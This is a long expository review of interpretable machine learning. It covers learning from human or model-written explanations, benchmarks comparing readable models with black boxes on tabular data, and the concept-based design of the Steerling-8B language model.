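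A film review may be 700 words long, and an algorithm that learns from labels alone has to compare many reviews to find out which words matter. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, call this the "credit assignment" problem. If a person highlights words that matter, such as "tedious", the algorithm should need fewer examples.

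Explanations can also provide information that labels can't. If a watermark appears on every training image of one class and on no others, a million more labeled images from the same source wouldn't reveal that a classifier was relying on the watermark. A person who knows the watermark is irrelevant can say so in one sentence. This is the strongest argument for teaching with explanations, but it requires somebody to know which pattern is accidental.

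### Marking the evidence in advance

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases in a film review that indicate whether someone should see the film. One of the three researchers highlighted eight or nine passages in each of 1,800 reviews. Their classifier gives each of 17,744 words a weight and predicts that a review is positive if the weights of its words add up to a high total.

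For each highlighted passage, a program makes a copy of the review without it. Training then adds the requirement

(w·x − w·v) × y ≥ μ

where w·x is the score of the original review, w·v is the score of the copy, y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is a margin. Removing evidence that a person found important must make the classifier less sure by at least μ. Suppose a positive review scores 1.3, and 1.1 without the word "enchanting". With μ = 0.5, the drop of 0.2 is too small, so training raises the weight of "enchanting". The algorithm can violate the requirement at a price, because annotators make mistakes.

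With 1,600 training reviews, adding highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had highlights, accuracy was still 91.7%. A classifier trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages removed, so the rest of the text also mattered. In a follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Zaidan and Eisner obtained significant gains from each annotator's highlights, so the result did not depend on one unusually careful person.

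### Penalising the wrong reasons

People can also mark what should not count. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on such features. For one training example, their loss is

L = −Σ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σ (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers, where yₖ indicates the true class and ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k. In the second term, A_d is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much the prediction changes when that feature changes slightly. The last term keeps the network's learned numbers θ small.

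Take a model with two features, the shape of a pen stroke (x₁) and the shade of a grey patch (x₂), both equal to 1 in a training image. The model gives the correct class the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)), and the derivative works out as w_d × (1 − 2ŷ), where ŷ is that probability. A person marks the patch as irrelevant. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.001, three models compare as follows:

| Weights (stroke, patch) | Loss without the penalty | Penalty | Total | Probability of the correct class if x₂ = −1 |
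|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0.034 | 0 | **0.034** | 98% |
| 0, 4 | 0.034 | 1.487 | 1.521 | 2% |
| 2, 2 | **0.026** | 0.372 | 0.398 | 50% |

All three models make the same prediction for the training image. Without the penalty, the model that uses only the stroke does as well as the one that uses only the patch, and a mixture of the two does best. With the penalty, the model that uses only the stroke does best by a wide margin.

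Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. Their network scored 96% on ordinary test images. With the squares, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. When they penalised the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary images.

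In another experiment, either of two rules predicted the class of tiny coloured images. When the network was penalised for using any pixel that one of the rules did not need, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. But when it was penalised for using the pixels of the easier rule, it had to learn the harder one and at first did worse than with no penalty, so good explanations can also increase the amount of data a model needs.

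Designers usually choose settings like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same grey squares, a model that relies on the squares will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the term for wrong answers.

They also offer a version for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. A program trains a network, marks the features the network relies on most, and trains another network to avoid them. After several rounds, an expert chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, the second network had already stopped relying on the squares. The method resembles a search through the Rashomon set for models that are accurate for different reasons.

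Ross and colleagues cite the asthma case as a motive for their work. The penalty could stop a network from treating asthma as protective, but the network still could not learn that asthma is dangerous, because the data contain no untreated patients.

### Correcting a model in rounds

With interactive methods, people don't have to know the accidental pattern in advance, because the model's explanations can reveal it. Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting's CAIPI (2019) repeats four steps:

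1. A program picks an unlabelled example about which the model is unsure.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME highlights the parts of the input behind it.
3. A person corrects the label if necessary. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program makes copies of the example with the marked parts changed at random, gives them the same label, and adds them to the training data.

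If the beer model highlights "the price is fair", the copies might mention a low price or an outrageous one, but they all keep the same aroma rating. Because the corrections are ordinary training examples, they work with any kind of model, while the penalty of Ross and colleagues requires a model with gradients.

People can also correct a global part of a model, such as a prototype. In ProtoPDebug, which Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues introduced in 2022, a person reviews the prototypes of a network such as ProtoPNet and rejects those that show, for example, the sky behind a bird. Further training penalises prototypes that match the rejected patches. Each rejection affects every image that the prototype would have matched, whereas correcting a score in a concept bottleneck changes a single prediction.

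An expert can correct an additive model without retraining it by redrawing a feature's curve. In the pneumonia model, an expert could set the asthma term to 0. Deleting the asthma column before training would work less well, because related features such as chronic lung disease could absorb part of the same misleading effect. Some of that effect may remain in the related features' curves even after the edit.

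### Reasons written by a larger model

Reasons written by people are expensive to collect, but since 2022 large language models have been able to write plausible ones. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used reasons written by Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, to train much smaller models. One example asks how much more carpet is needed for a room of 11 by 15 feet if the owner already has 16 square feet. The written reason for the answer, 149 square feet, includes the rule that area is length times width, which a small model might need many examples to learn from answers alone.

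The small model learns two tasks, with the loss

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

The model is trained to produce the answer when the input starts with one marker and the reason when it starts with another. In use, it produces only the answer, so the reasons add no computation at that stage. But they also fail the computation-path test, because they influence what the model learns and are not used in its later predictions.

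On e-SNLI, a model with 220 million parameters did better when trained with reasons on an eighth of the data than when trained on labels alone with all of it. Adding reasons reduced the data needed to beat labels-only training by 75% on a harder dataset of the same type, 25% on common-sense questions and 20% on arithmetic problems. A model with 770 million parameters, trained with reasons on 80% of the data, beat PaLM on one benchmark. The same model trained on labels alone struggled to match PaLM even with all of the data.

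### Where explanations added nothing

Other careful attempts failed. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, first built an artificial task in which explanations should help. Each input is a row of 20 numbers, such as one beginning 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The number 962 stands for the list (80, 40, 17, 27), which is the explanation. The 1 after it means that the label depends on the first pair in the list, specifically on whether the row contains more 80s than 40s. A 2 would mean comparing 17s with 27s.

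The training data had 5,000 rows and 500 different lists. For each new row, a retrieval model looked up explanations of earlier rows and passed them to the classifier as additional input. Accuracy exceeded 98%, about 37 points higher than without explanations. Without explanations but with ten times as many rows, accuracy reached 87%.

Hase and Bansal then applied the method to three real datasets and found no significant gain at any training size. Two of the datasets, SemEval and TACRED, involve classifying the relation between two things in a sentence. With all the training data, accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.4% on e-SNLI and from 88.3% to 88.6% on TACRED, and stayed at 76.9% on SemEval. Increasing the number of labelled TACRED sentences from 5,000 to 10,000 added a significant 1.3 points. SemEval and TACRED had only about 200 explanations each, but e-SNLI had more than half a million.

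In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained Lei and colleagues' two-network model to select the words that people had highlighted. They compared it with an ordinary BERT classifier, then adjusted the training to suit the highlights better.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Trained on highlights | Best adjusted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
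| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Plain training on highlights lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best adjusted versions gained 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points over ordinary BERT, though the 0.4-point gain is not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues chose each of these versions from 36 or 72 variants, which gave their method many more chances at a high score than ordinary BERT had.

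The highlights in MultiRC contained useful information, since an ordinary classifier's accuracy rose from 68% to 74% when it received only the highlighted sentences. This gain disappeared when about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Plain training treats both errors alike, so the adjusted versions put more weight on finding every important word, or select whole sentences. The best version on each dataset also tagged the important words instead of hiding the others. This let the predictor read the full text, so these models gained accuracy by giving up the guarantee that made select-then-predict models attractive, which is that the prediction depends only on the selected words.

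### What separates gains from null results

The most important condition is that an explanation must add information that the model lacks and can't easily infer. When Hase and Bansal reduced their artificial task to a few lists, the classifier learned from the labels which numbers to compare, and the explanations became unnecessary. The classifier of Zaidan and colleagues had to learn the weight of every word from at most 1,600 reviews. BERT, in contrast, was pretrained on a great deal of text, so it probably doesn't need human highlights to learn that a word like "tedious" is negative. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, it did very well on film reviews without them. Distillation is easier to reconcile with this condition, because PaLM was far larger than its students and could supply knowledge that they lacked.

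The training algorithm also has to specify how the model should use an explanation. In one experiment, Hase and Bansal made the irrelevant pair of numbers agree perfectly with the relevant pair in training, and the explanation named only the relevant pair. Test accuracy was still only about 75%, which is what a classifier would get by responding to either pair. The explanation was simply two more numbers at the end of the input row, and nothing in the training made the classifier treat them as an instruction. Ross and colleagues succeeded in a similar situation because their loss penalizes the model for responding to features marked as irrelevant.

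Gains also depend on the test data, as with the correlated beer ratings. Ruling out an accidental pattern helps when the pattern no longer holds there, as happened with the grey squares. But explanations don't always help when the data changes. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results as varied and cites a 2025 study in which highlights did not necessarily improve classification in a new domain. Highlights show which words support an answer, but this may not rule out the particular pattern that fails in the new domain.

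Finally, human highlights can be incomplete or reveal the label. In MultiRC, about a quarter of them were not enough for the classifier to answer correctly. Carton and colleagues ignored these highlights in training, but this did not help, perhaps because it left too few examples. In e-SNLI, a classifier that had also trained on highlighted text was nearly always right when given the human highlights. Carton and colleagues suspect that the highlights revealed the label, since annotators had followed different instructions for different labels. A model can't use that clue on new sentences that nobody has highlighted.

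### Models that write, check and revise the reasons

By 2025, distillation from written reasons had become a standard way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek had R1 write solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition mentioned earlier, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Unlike the student models of Hsieh and colleagues, these models write out their reasons before they answer, so the reasons are part of the computation that produces the answer.

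It is less clear that such reasons have to be correct. Dacheng Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on long chains of thought with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The student may therefore mainly learn how to organise a solution, such as when to check a step or try another approach, rather than the facts in each chain.

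In July 2026, Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, presented a system called RashomonLLM that needs no human explanations. It handles tables of data, with three language-model agents working in a loop:

1. The explanation agent reads labelled records and writes rules, for example that a high balance makes a bank customer more likely to leave if the customer joined recently. In each round the program hides a random 20% of the features, so that the agent also considers less obvious ones.
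2. The prediction agent receives the rules with new records and has to base its predictions on them.
3. The reflection agent receives a sample of the wrong predictions, looks for the rules responsible and revises the explanation.

The loop stops when the error no longer falls. The system runs it from 50 differently worded prompts and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations. Li tested the system on data about bank customers and on records of which live streams people clicked on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform.

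| Version | Bank customers | Live-stream clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | **92.1%** | **77.1%** |
| Best competing model | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Prediction without explanation | 90.3% | 65.0% |
| Loop without reflection | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| Loop with an irrelevant explanation of equal length | not tested | 71.1% |

Li concludes that explanation and prediction help each other. The bank results support this only for explanations that the system revises. Without reflection, the system did 6.5 points worse than a language model that predicted with no explanation. The system uses its rules to make predictions, so bad rules make the predictions worse.

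Revising the live-stream rules made them more accurate. The first version predicted clicks partly from the price of the user's device and was right 66.8% of the time on held-out records. After one round of reflection, the rules relied on how often the user had clicked before and no longer required an expensive device. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, and two more rounds brought it to 77.1%.

The reflection agent does some of the work that a person does in CAIPI, but it learns only from wrong predictions. If the held-out data also contained the grey squares or the watermarks, relying on them would cause no errors there, and the agent would have nothing to correct. The doctors recognised the asthma problem because they knew something about hospitals that was not in the table.

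### What reasons cost

Highlighting takes less extra time than one might expect, because an annotator already has to find some evidence to choose a label. Three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as only to label it. The fourth, who was the fastest at labelling, took 4.5 times as long.

| Method | What people supply | Cost |
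|---|---|---|
| Highlights (Zaidan and colleagues) | Labels and 5 to 11 passages per review | 1.6 to 4.5 times the time for labels alone |
| Penalty (Ross and colleagues) | Features to ignore | As few as 50 marked images, 0.2% of the data, in the coloured-image test |
| Distillation (Hsieh and colleagues) | A few worked examples for the prompt | Running a 540-billion-parameter model on the training data |
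| RashomonLLM (Li) | Labels | About 20 minutes of training per round on eight GPUs, compared with under a minute for a standard method |

These figures allow a rough comparison for equal annotation time. If highlighting doubles the time per review, highlighting 800 reviews takes as long as labelling 1,600. The accuracies were 89.3% and 88.5%, a difference of fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200. Labelling all 800 but highlighting only half gave 89.2% and would take a quarter less time than labelling 1,600. The annotator who took 4.5 times as long could highlight only about 355 reviews in the time needed to label 1,600, so more labels might well be a better use of that annotator's time.

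### An experiment to separate reasons from effort

The gain in the film reviews can't have come from better labels, because the labels came from the reviewers' own ratings and were the same with and without highlights. Annotators who choose the labels themselves may read more carefully and choose better ones if they have to justify them. Human judgement about each film review may not have been essential to the gain, since *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatically generated highlights helped just as much as human ones.

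Li comes closest to testing whether an explanation's content matters, by using irrelevant explanations. These raised accuracy on live-stream clicks from 65.0% to 71.1%, about half of the full system's gain, which must therefore come from the repeated training or the additional text. Relevant explanations added the other six points. However, the test involved no human annotators, and irrelevant explanations may mislead a model as well as fail to inform it.

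To settle the question for human reasons, researchers could give two groups of annotators the same number of paid hours. One group would only label, and the other would label and highlight. The researchers would then train the same model in five ways:

- on all the labels from the first group
- on a random part of those labels, equal in number to the second group's
- on the second group's labels, with the highlights discarded
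- on the second group's labels, with the highlights moved to random passages of the same length
- on the second group's labels and real highlights

If discarding the highlights makes no difference, the model gains nothing from them. If the model learns more from the second group's labels alone than from an equal number of the first group's, highlighting improved the labels. The reasons matter only if the real highlights work better than the random ones, and they are worth paying for only if they also work better than the first group's full set of labels. The test would need a current pretrained model and two sets of test data, one like the training data and one in which a known accidental pattern no longer holds. Judging by the results so far, more labels would probably do at least as well on the first set, and marks that identify the accidental pattern would do clearly better on the second.

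## Does readability cost accuracy on tabular data?

If a fully readable model is already as accurate as a neural network, training the network on explanations is less urgent. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. The best evidence comes from tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns.

Rudin considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and calls a chart of it in DARPA's announcement of its explainable-AI programme "fictional". Rudin argues that belief in the trade-off has led many researchers not to look for a readable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes it as "absolutely magical" that so many real datasets have simple, accurate models. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), however, reports that many practitioners hesitate to give up the accuracy of black boxes and prefer to explain them afterwards.

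The two sides are partly answering different questions. A few datasets with excellent readable models are enough to show that readability does not always reduce accuracy, but a practitioner wants to know how much accuracy a readable model would lose on their own data.

### Readable methods compared with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It tested nine readable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where it chooses between two classes. The paper's total of 16 methods counts four twice because they appear in both groups.

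The regression results showed a clear ranking. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the additive models built from shallow trees, did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Decision trees, linear models and a method that averages the most similar training cases did worst. The researchers could also predict fairly well from a dataset's properties which of two methods would do better on it. For example, linear models did badly when the relationship between inputs and outcome was curved.

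In classification, EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly. The remaining methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Dataset properties were little help in predicting which method would perform best, so Billa and colleagues advise practitioners to train several models and compare them.

Sparse models took longer to train. GOSDT, which searches for the best small decision tree, produced much smaller trees than the standard greedy method, with similar accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long. For many organisations, longer training matters less than lower accuracy.

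Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with each other, so the top-ranked method in their study could still be much less accurate than a black box such as a neural network.

### Readable models against black boxes

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compares seven kinds of additive model with linear models, decision trees and five black boxes on ten regression and ten classification datasets. The black boxes included random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The additive models were competitive with the black boxes. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but twenty datasets are too few to show where additive models fall behind.

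Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) used a larger and more carefully chosen collection of datasets in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data and tasks for which nobody would use tabular data. TabArena is a public leaderboard that is still being updated, and the results below are from its first version, in June 2025.

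The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A rating gap of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of the time. The top model, a neural network called RealMLP, had a rating of 1569, and the best version of the EBM had 1292. Given this 277-point gap, RealMLP should have the lower error on about 83% of datasets.

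Much of this gap comes from tuning. With default settings, the EBM scored 1202, close to two popular black boxes, LightGBM (1206) and XGBoost (1229), though CatBoost scored 1432. Erickson and colleagues then tried 200 more settings for each model and combined that model's best versions, which raised LightGBM's score by 326 points and the EBM's by only 90.

Elo ratings don't measure the size of a win, so a model that is only slightly better on every dataset gets a very high rating, even if the difference is unnoticeable in use. Erickson and colleagues therefore also compare each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. RealMLP's figure is not zero because no model was best on every dataset.

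The results for individual datasets vary much more than these averages suggest. The table shows seven of the 51 datasets, with the tuned and combined version of each model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it, so higher is better. For the datasets in the table without an AUC, it gives the typical error (root mean square), so lower is better.

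| Data | Measure | Linear model | EBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.849 |
| Medical insurance costs | Error, dollars | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,535 |
| Diamond prices | Error, dollars | 1,144 | 612 | 514 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Error, decibels | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
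| Protein structure | Error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.13 |

On the FICO loan data, RealMLP ordered one more pair in a thousand correctly than the EBM did. Rudin and colleagues had also found that very different models perform about equally well on these data. The EBM did slightly better than RealMLP on diabetes and insurance costs, but its error was 35% larger on protein structure and 74% larger on aerofoil noise.

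The Rashomon argument, that noisy outcomes leave room for many good models, explains part of this pattern. Whether someone repays a loan depends on many things that are not in the table, such as a future illness, and no model can recover them. The sound an aerofoil makes follows from physical laws and a few measured quantities, so a more flexible model has more structure to learn. An EBM includes effects of single features and selected pairs, and may miss effects that depend on three or more features. But noise can't explain the whole pattern, because whether a driver accepts a coupon is surely noisy too, and RealMLP ordered 42 more pairs per thousand correctly on that task.

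An EBM is also one of the more flexible readable models. Erickson and colleagues tuned it for accuracy alone, so the most accurate versions may contain more pairwise terms than a person would want to study. The table therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of much simpler models, such as rule lists with three rules or trees with seven leaves.

### When the new data are different

Erickson and colleagues chose datasets that can be split at random into training and test data. In practice, new cases often differ from the training data, and a readable model might then have an advantage because it is simpler.

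Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested whether readability costs accuracy with a new additive model that has a smooth curve for every feature and a smooth surface for every pair of features. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets. Its readability is more doubtful. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had 46 features and ten pairwise terms, whereas a model with every pair of those features would have 1,035. Training pushes unneeded terms towards zero, but some fitted surfaces had bumps where there were no data.

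To create a shift, the researchers removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset and used it as the test set. A search algorithm moved the region until a simple model trained on the remaining data could no longer predict it well. They then compared the additive model with LightGBM on 22 regression datasets using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

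The additive model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49), but the median was only 0.12, and two datasets account for more than 60% of the summed difference. On one of these two, a dataset of laptop prices, both models did worse than predicting the average price for every laptop.

Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest a reason for the advantage. Suppose the training data contain large houses near the city centre and small houses far from it, but no large houses far away. A model that fits one curve for size and another for distance still has data along the whole length of both curves, while a model that treats each combination of features as a separate region has no data for large, distant houses.

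However, the researchers left out datasets on which both models had a negative R² after the shift. On two of these, both about computer activity, the additive model scored −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored about −5.5 on each. An R² of −111 means that the squared error was 112 times what it would have been from always predicting the average. Including these two datasets would have reversed the average result. The additive model usually coped better with the shift, but when it failed, its errors could be very large.

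Billa and colleagues tested a different shift by withholding a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest values. EBMs and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the readable methods, while decision trees dropped. Neither study covers the problem in the pneumonia data, where a pattern in the old data would mislead a hospital that changed its treatment. Dimitriadis and colleagues leave shifts of that kind to future work.

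### Foundation models for tables

Since 2025, the strongest black boxes for tables have been foundation models, which developers train in advance for use on many datasets. TabPFN, the best-known family, was trained on millions of artificial tables. The user gives it the training rows with their outcomes and the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows and the second up to 10,000.

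TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, handles a million rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model ranks first on TabArena, 84 Elo points ahead of TabFM, another foundation model, and 130 ahead of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models. By the formula above, it should beat TabFM on about 62% of datasets and AutoGluon on about 68%. All of the top ten entries were foundation models or automated systems like AutoGluon. On a second benchmark with harder data, tuned neural networks, which are also opaque, still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and when the test cases came from later dates or from new groups, such as another hospital.

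Readable models have therefore caught up with boosted trees, but tabular foundation models have moved ahead. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models by average error on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. TabPFN's second version had a mean rank of 1.63, an EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30, where lower is better. A few years ago, a readable model that beat XGBoost would have been good evidence for Rudin's side. It no longer shows that a readable model can match the best black box, because TabPFN ranked ahead of both.

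### Making the new models readable

One response is to make the foundation model's last step readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this in February 2026 with a method called KernelICL. The foundation model converts every row x into a list of numbers h(x), and the prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes:

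ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−γ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of training case i, and γ controls how quickly a case loses influence with distance. Suppose a lender has three past borrowers, γ is 1, and the squared distances from a new applicant are as follows:

| Past borrower | Squared distance | Weight | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 66% | Yes |
| B | 1 | 30% | No |
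| C | 3 | 4% | Yes |

The predicted chance of default is 66% + 4% = 70%. A loan officer can look up borrower A and judge whether the comparison is fair. With thousands of training cases, the weight might be spread over too many to check this way, so Miftachov and colleagues measure the effective number of cases behind a prediction, which is about 2.1 in this example. Raising γ concentrates the weight on fewer cases, which makes the prediction easier to inspect but may make it less accurate.

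The underlying foundation model processes training rows and new rows differently, so a new applicant could get very different numbers from an identical applicant in the training data. KernelICL processes the training rows a second time as if they were new, so identical rows get identical numbers.

On 55 datasets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models. It uses the weights to compute its prediction, so the explanation is intrinsic, but it covers only the final average. It doesn't show why the network placed the applicant close to borrower A, which could be because of their incomes or their postcodes. The explanation is also local, so finding something like the asthma effect would require examining many cases.

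Jia and colleagues instead use the foundation model to choose an EBM's interaction terms. Their method, TabDistill, fits TabPFN to the data and applies a post-hoc method to find the combinations of features that matter most in its predictions. The most frequent combinations become the EBM's interaction terms. The EBM alone makes the final predictions, so mistakes in the post-hoc explanations can lower its accuracy but can't make its curves unfaithful. Among nine ways to choose the interactions, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 in regression, compared with 4.6 for the standard method. Some of the combinations it finds involve three features, which are harder to plot than pairs.

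In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tried to make an ordinary neural network readable. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into separate units, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those units. A program then describes each unit with a rule that picks out rows that strongly activate it, such as "unmarried, at most 37 years old and with little education". On six of seven datasets, the model's F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) was within about two points of XGBoost's or slightly higher. On the seventh, about types of forest, it was 6.4 points lower. Ordinary decision trees scored between 1.5 and 19 points below XGBoost.

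The model by Elhadri and colleagues is not fully interpretable, though they describe it that way. The rule about unmarried people covers only 61% of the rows that strongly activate its unit, and the program finds no rule for some units. A prediction about spam involves about three active units, which a person can check, but one about forests involves 115.

### How large a loss would matter?

Some of the gaps in accuracy are too small to detect. On data from 1,000 German credit applicants, the EBM had an AUC of 0.787 and LightGBM 0.796, but each model's score varied by about 0.02 depending on how Erickson and colleagues split the data. A lender with so few records could not tell which model is better and would lose no measurable accuracy by choosing the EBM, which is readable.

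Where the gap is real, how much it matters depends on the decision. The EBM's typical error on diamond prices is about $100 larger than RealMLP's. A dealer who prices thousands of stones would care about that, but someone insuring one ring probably wouldn't. For aerofoils, a difference of 0.8 decibels could change which design an engineer picks, though the engineer could still build and measure the best candidates.

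In medicine and criminal justice, a wrong decision does much more harm, but so does an undetected fault in the model. Suppose an opaque model misclassifies 8% of patients in tests and a readable one 9%. If staff find and correct a fault like the asthma effect in the readable model, and this prevents wrong decisions for more than 1% of patients, the readable model is better in use. A test on randomly split data would still favour the uncorrected model, because asthmatic patients in the test data also survived more often. This argument depends on someone noticing the fault, and it becomes weaker as the accuracy gap grows. Correcting a fault would rarely make up for a gap of ten percentage points.

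The evidence so far supports Rudin's view for many noisy decisions about people, where a good additive model loses little or no accuracy, but not the broader belief that readable models match black boxes on tabular data in general. Several of the tests with large accuracy gaps have outcomes that depend closely on the measured inputs, and foundation models have probably widened those gaps.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare TabPFN-3.5 and tuned boosted trees with readable models of limited size, such as trees with at most ten leaves and additive models with at most twenty terms. Without such a limit, a supposedly readable model could become accurate by growing too large to read. The test data should come from later years and other institutions than the training data, and decision-makers should say beforehand how much extra error they would accept. Experts should also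 be able to correct the readable models before the test, since the argument for these models depends largely on such corrections.

Small trees would be especially informative to include in the comparison. If a tree that GOSDT has proved optimal still does much worse than TabPFN-3.5 on both the training and test data, better search can't close the gap, so the designer has to allow a larger tree or choose another format.

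## Can large language models be built to explain themselves?

An additive model can draw a readable curve for each column of a table because the columns already have names. Text has no such columns, so developers who want a language model to compute a readable sum must first define its terms. The company Guide Labs tried this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* described it in detail that August. The model scores each candidate word by adding up contributions from concepts such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations".

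### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues needed 112 attributes. A general language model needs names for nearly everything people write about, and no team of annotators could label 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) by hand. Guide Labs automated the work:

1. A program cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. An existing language model from the company Mistral gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, which produced 14 million different tags.
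2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. The Mistral model rated how coherent the groups were, and about 17,000 failed. It then named the others, and a program merged near-duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts.
3. Guide Labs trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and used it to label the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

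The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone and eight concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The labels are noisy. The Mistral model rated how well the smaller model's labels fitted their chunks, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 "very strongly present". The names did better in a test where eight people saw the words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts at most 2.72. However, this test covered only 34 concepts, and in an earlier round people had judged 17% of the word lists too incoherent to suggest any concept.

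### The layer before the output

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. For each blank, an ordinary opaque network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. Most language models pass h directly to an output layer that scores every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

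To compute the known part, a small network gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a vector, learned in training, and the known part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its score. The unknown part works the same way, with about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual is what remains of h after both parts are subtracted. In the finished model, the known part uses only the 32 highest-scoring concepts and the unknown part the top 128.

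The output layer is linear, so a token's score is the sum of what the three parts contribute. Suppose the model is filling a blank in a letter about a rented flat and considers the word "lease" (the numbers are invented):

| Part | Contribution to the score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 3.1 | 62% |
| Unknown concepts | 1.4 | 28% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 10% |
| **Sum** | **5.0** | |

Guide Labs measures "concept contribution" by adding the known and unknown shares. In this example, the total is 90%, although the named concepts contribute only 62%. The measured averages for Steerling-8B, 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, also combine the two shares, so they don't show how much of the output the named concepts explain. The measure also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the unknown part had contributed −1.4, the score would have been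 2.2, but the concept contribution would still have been 90%.

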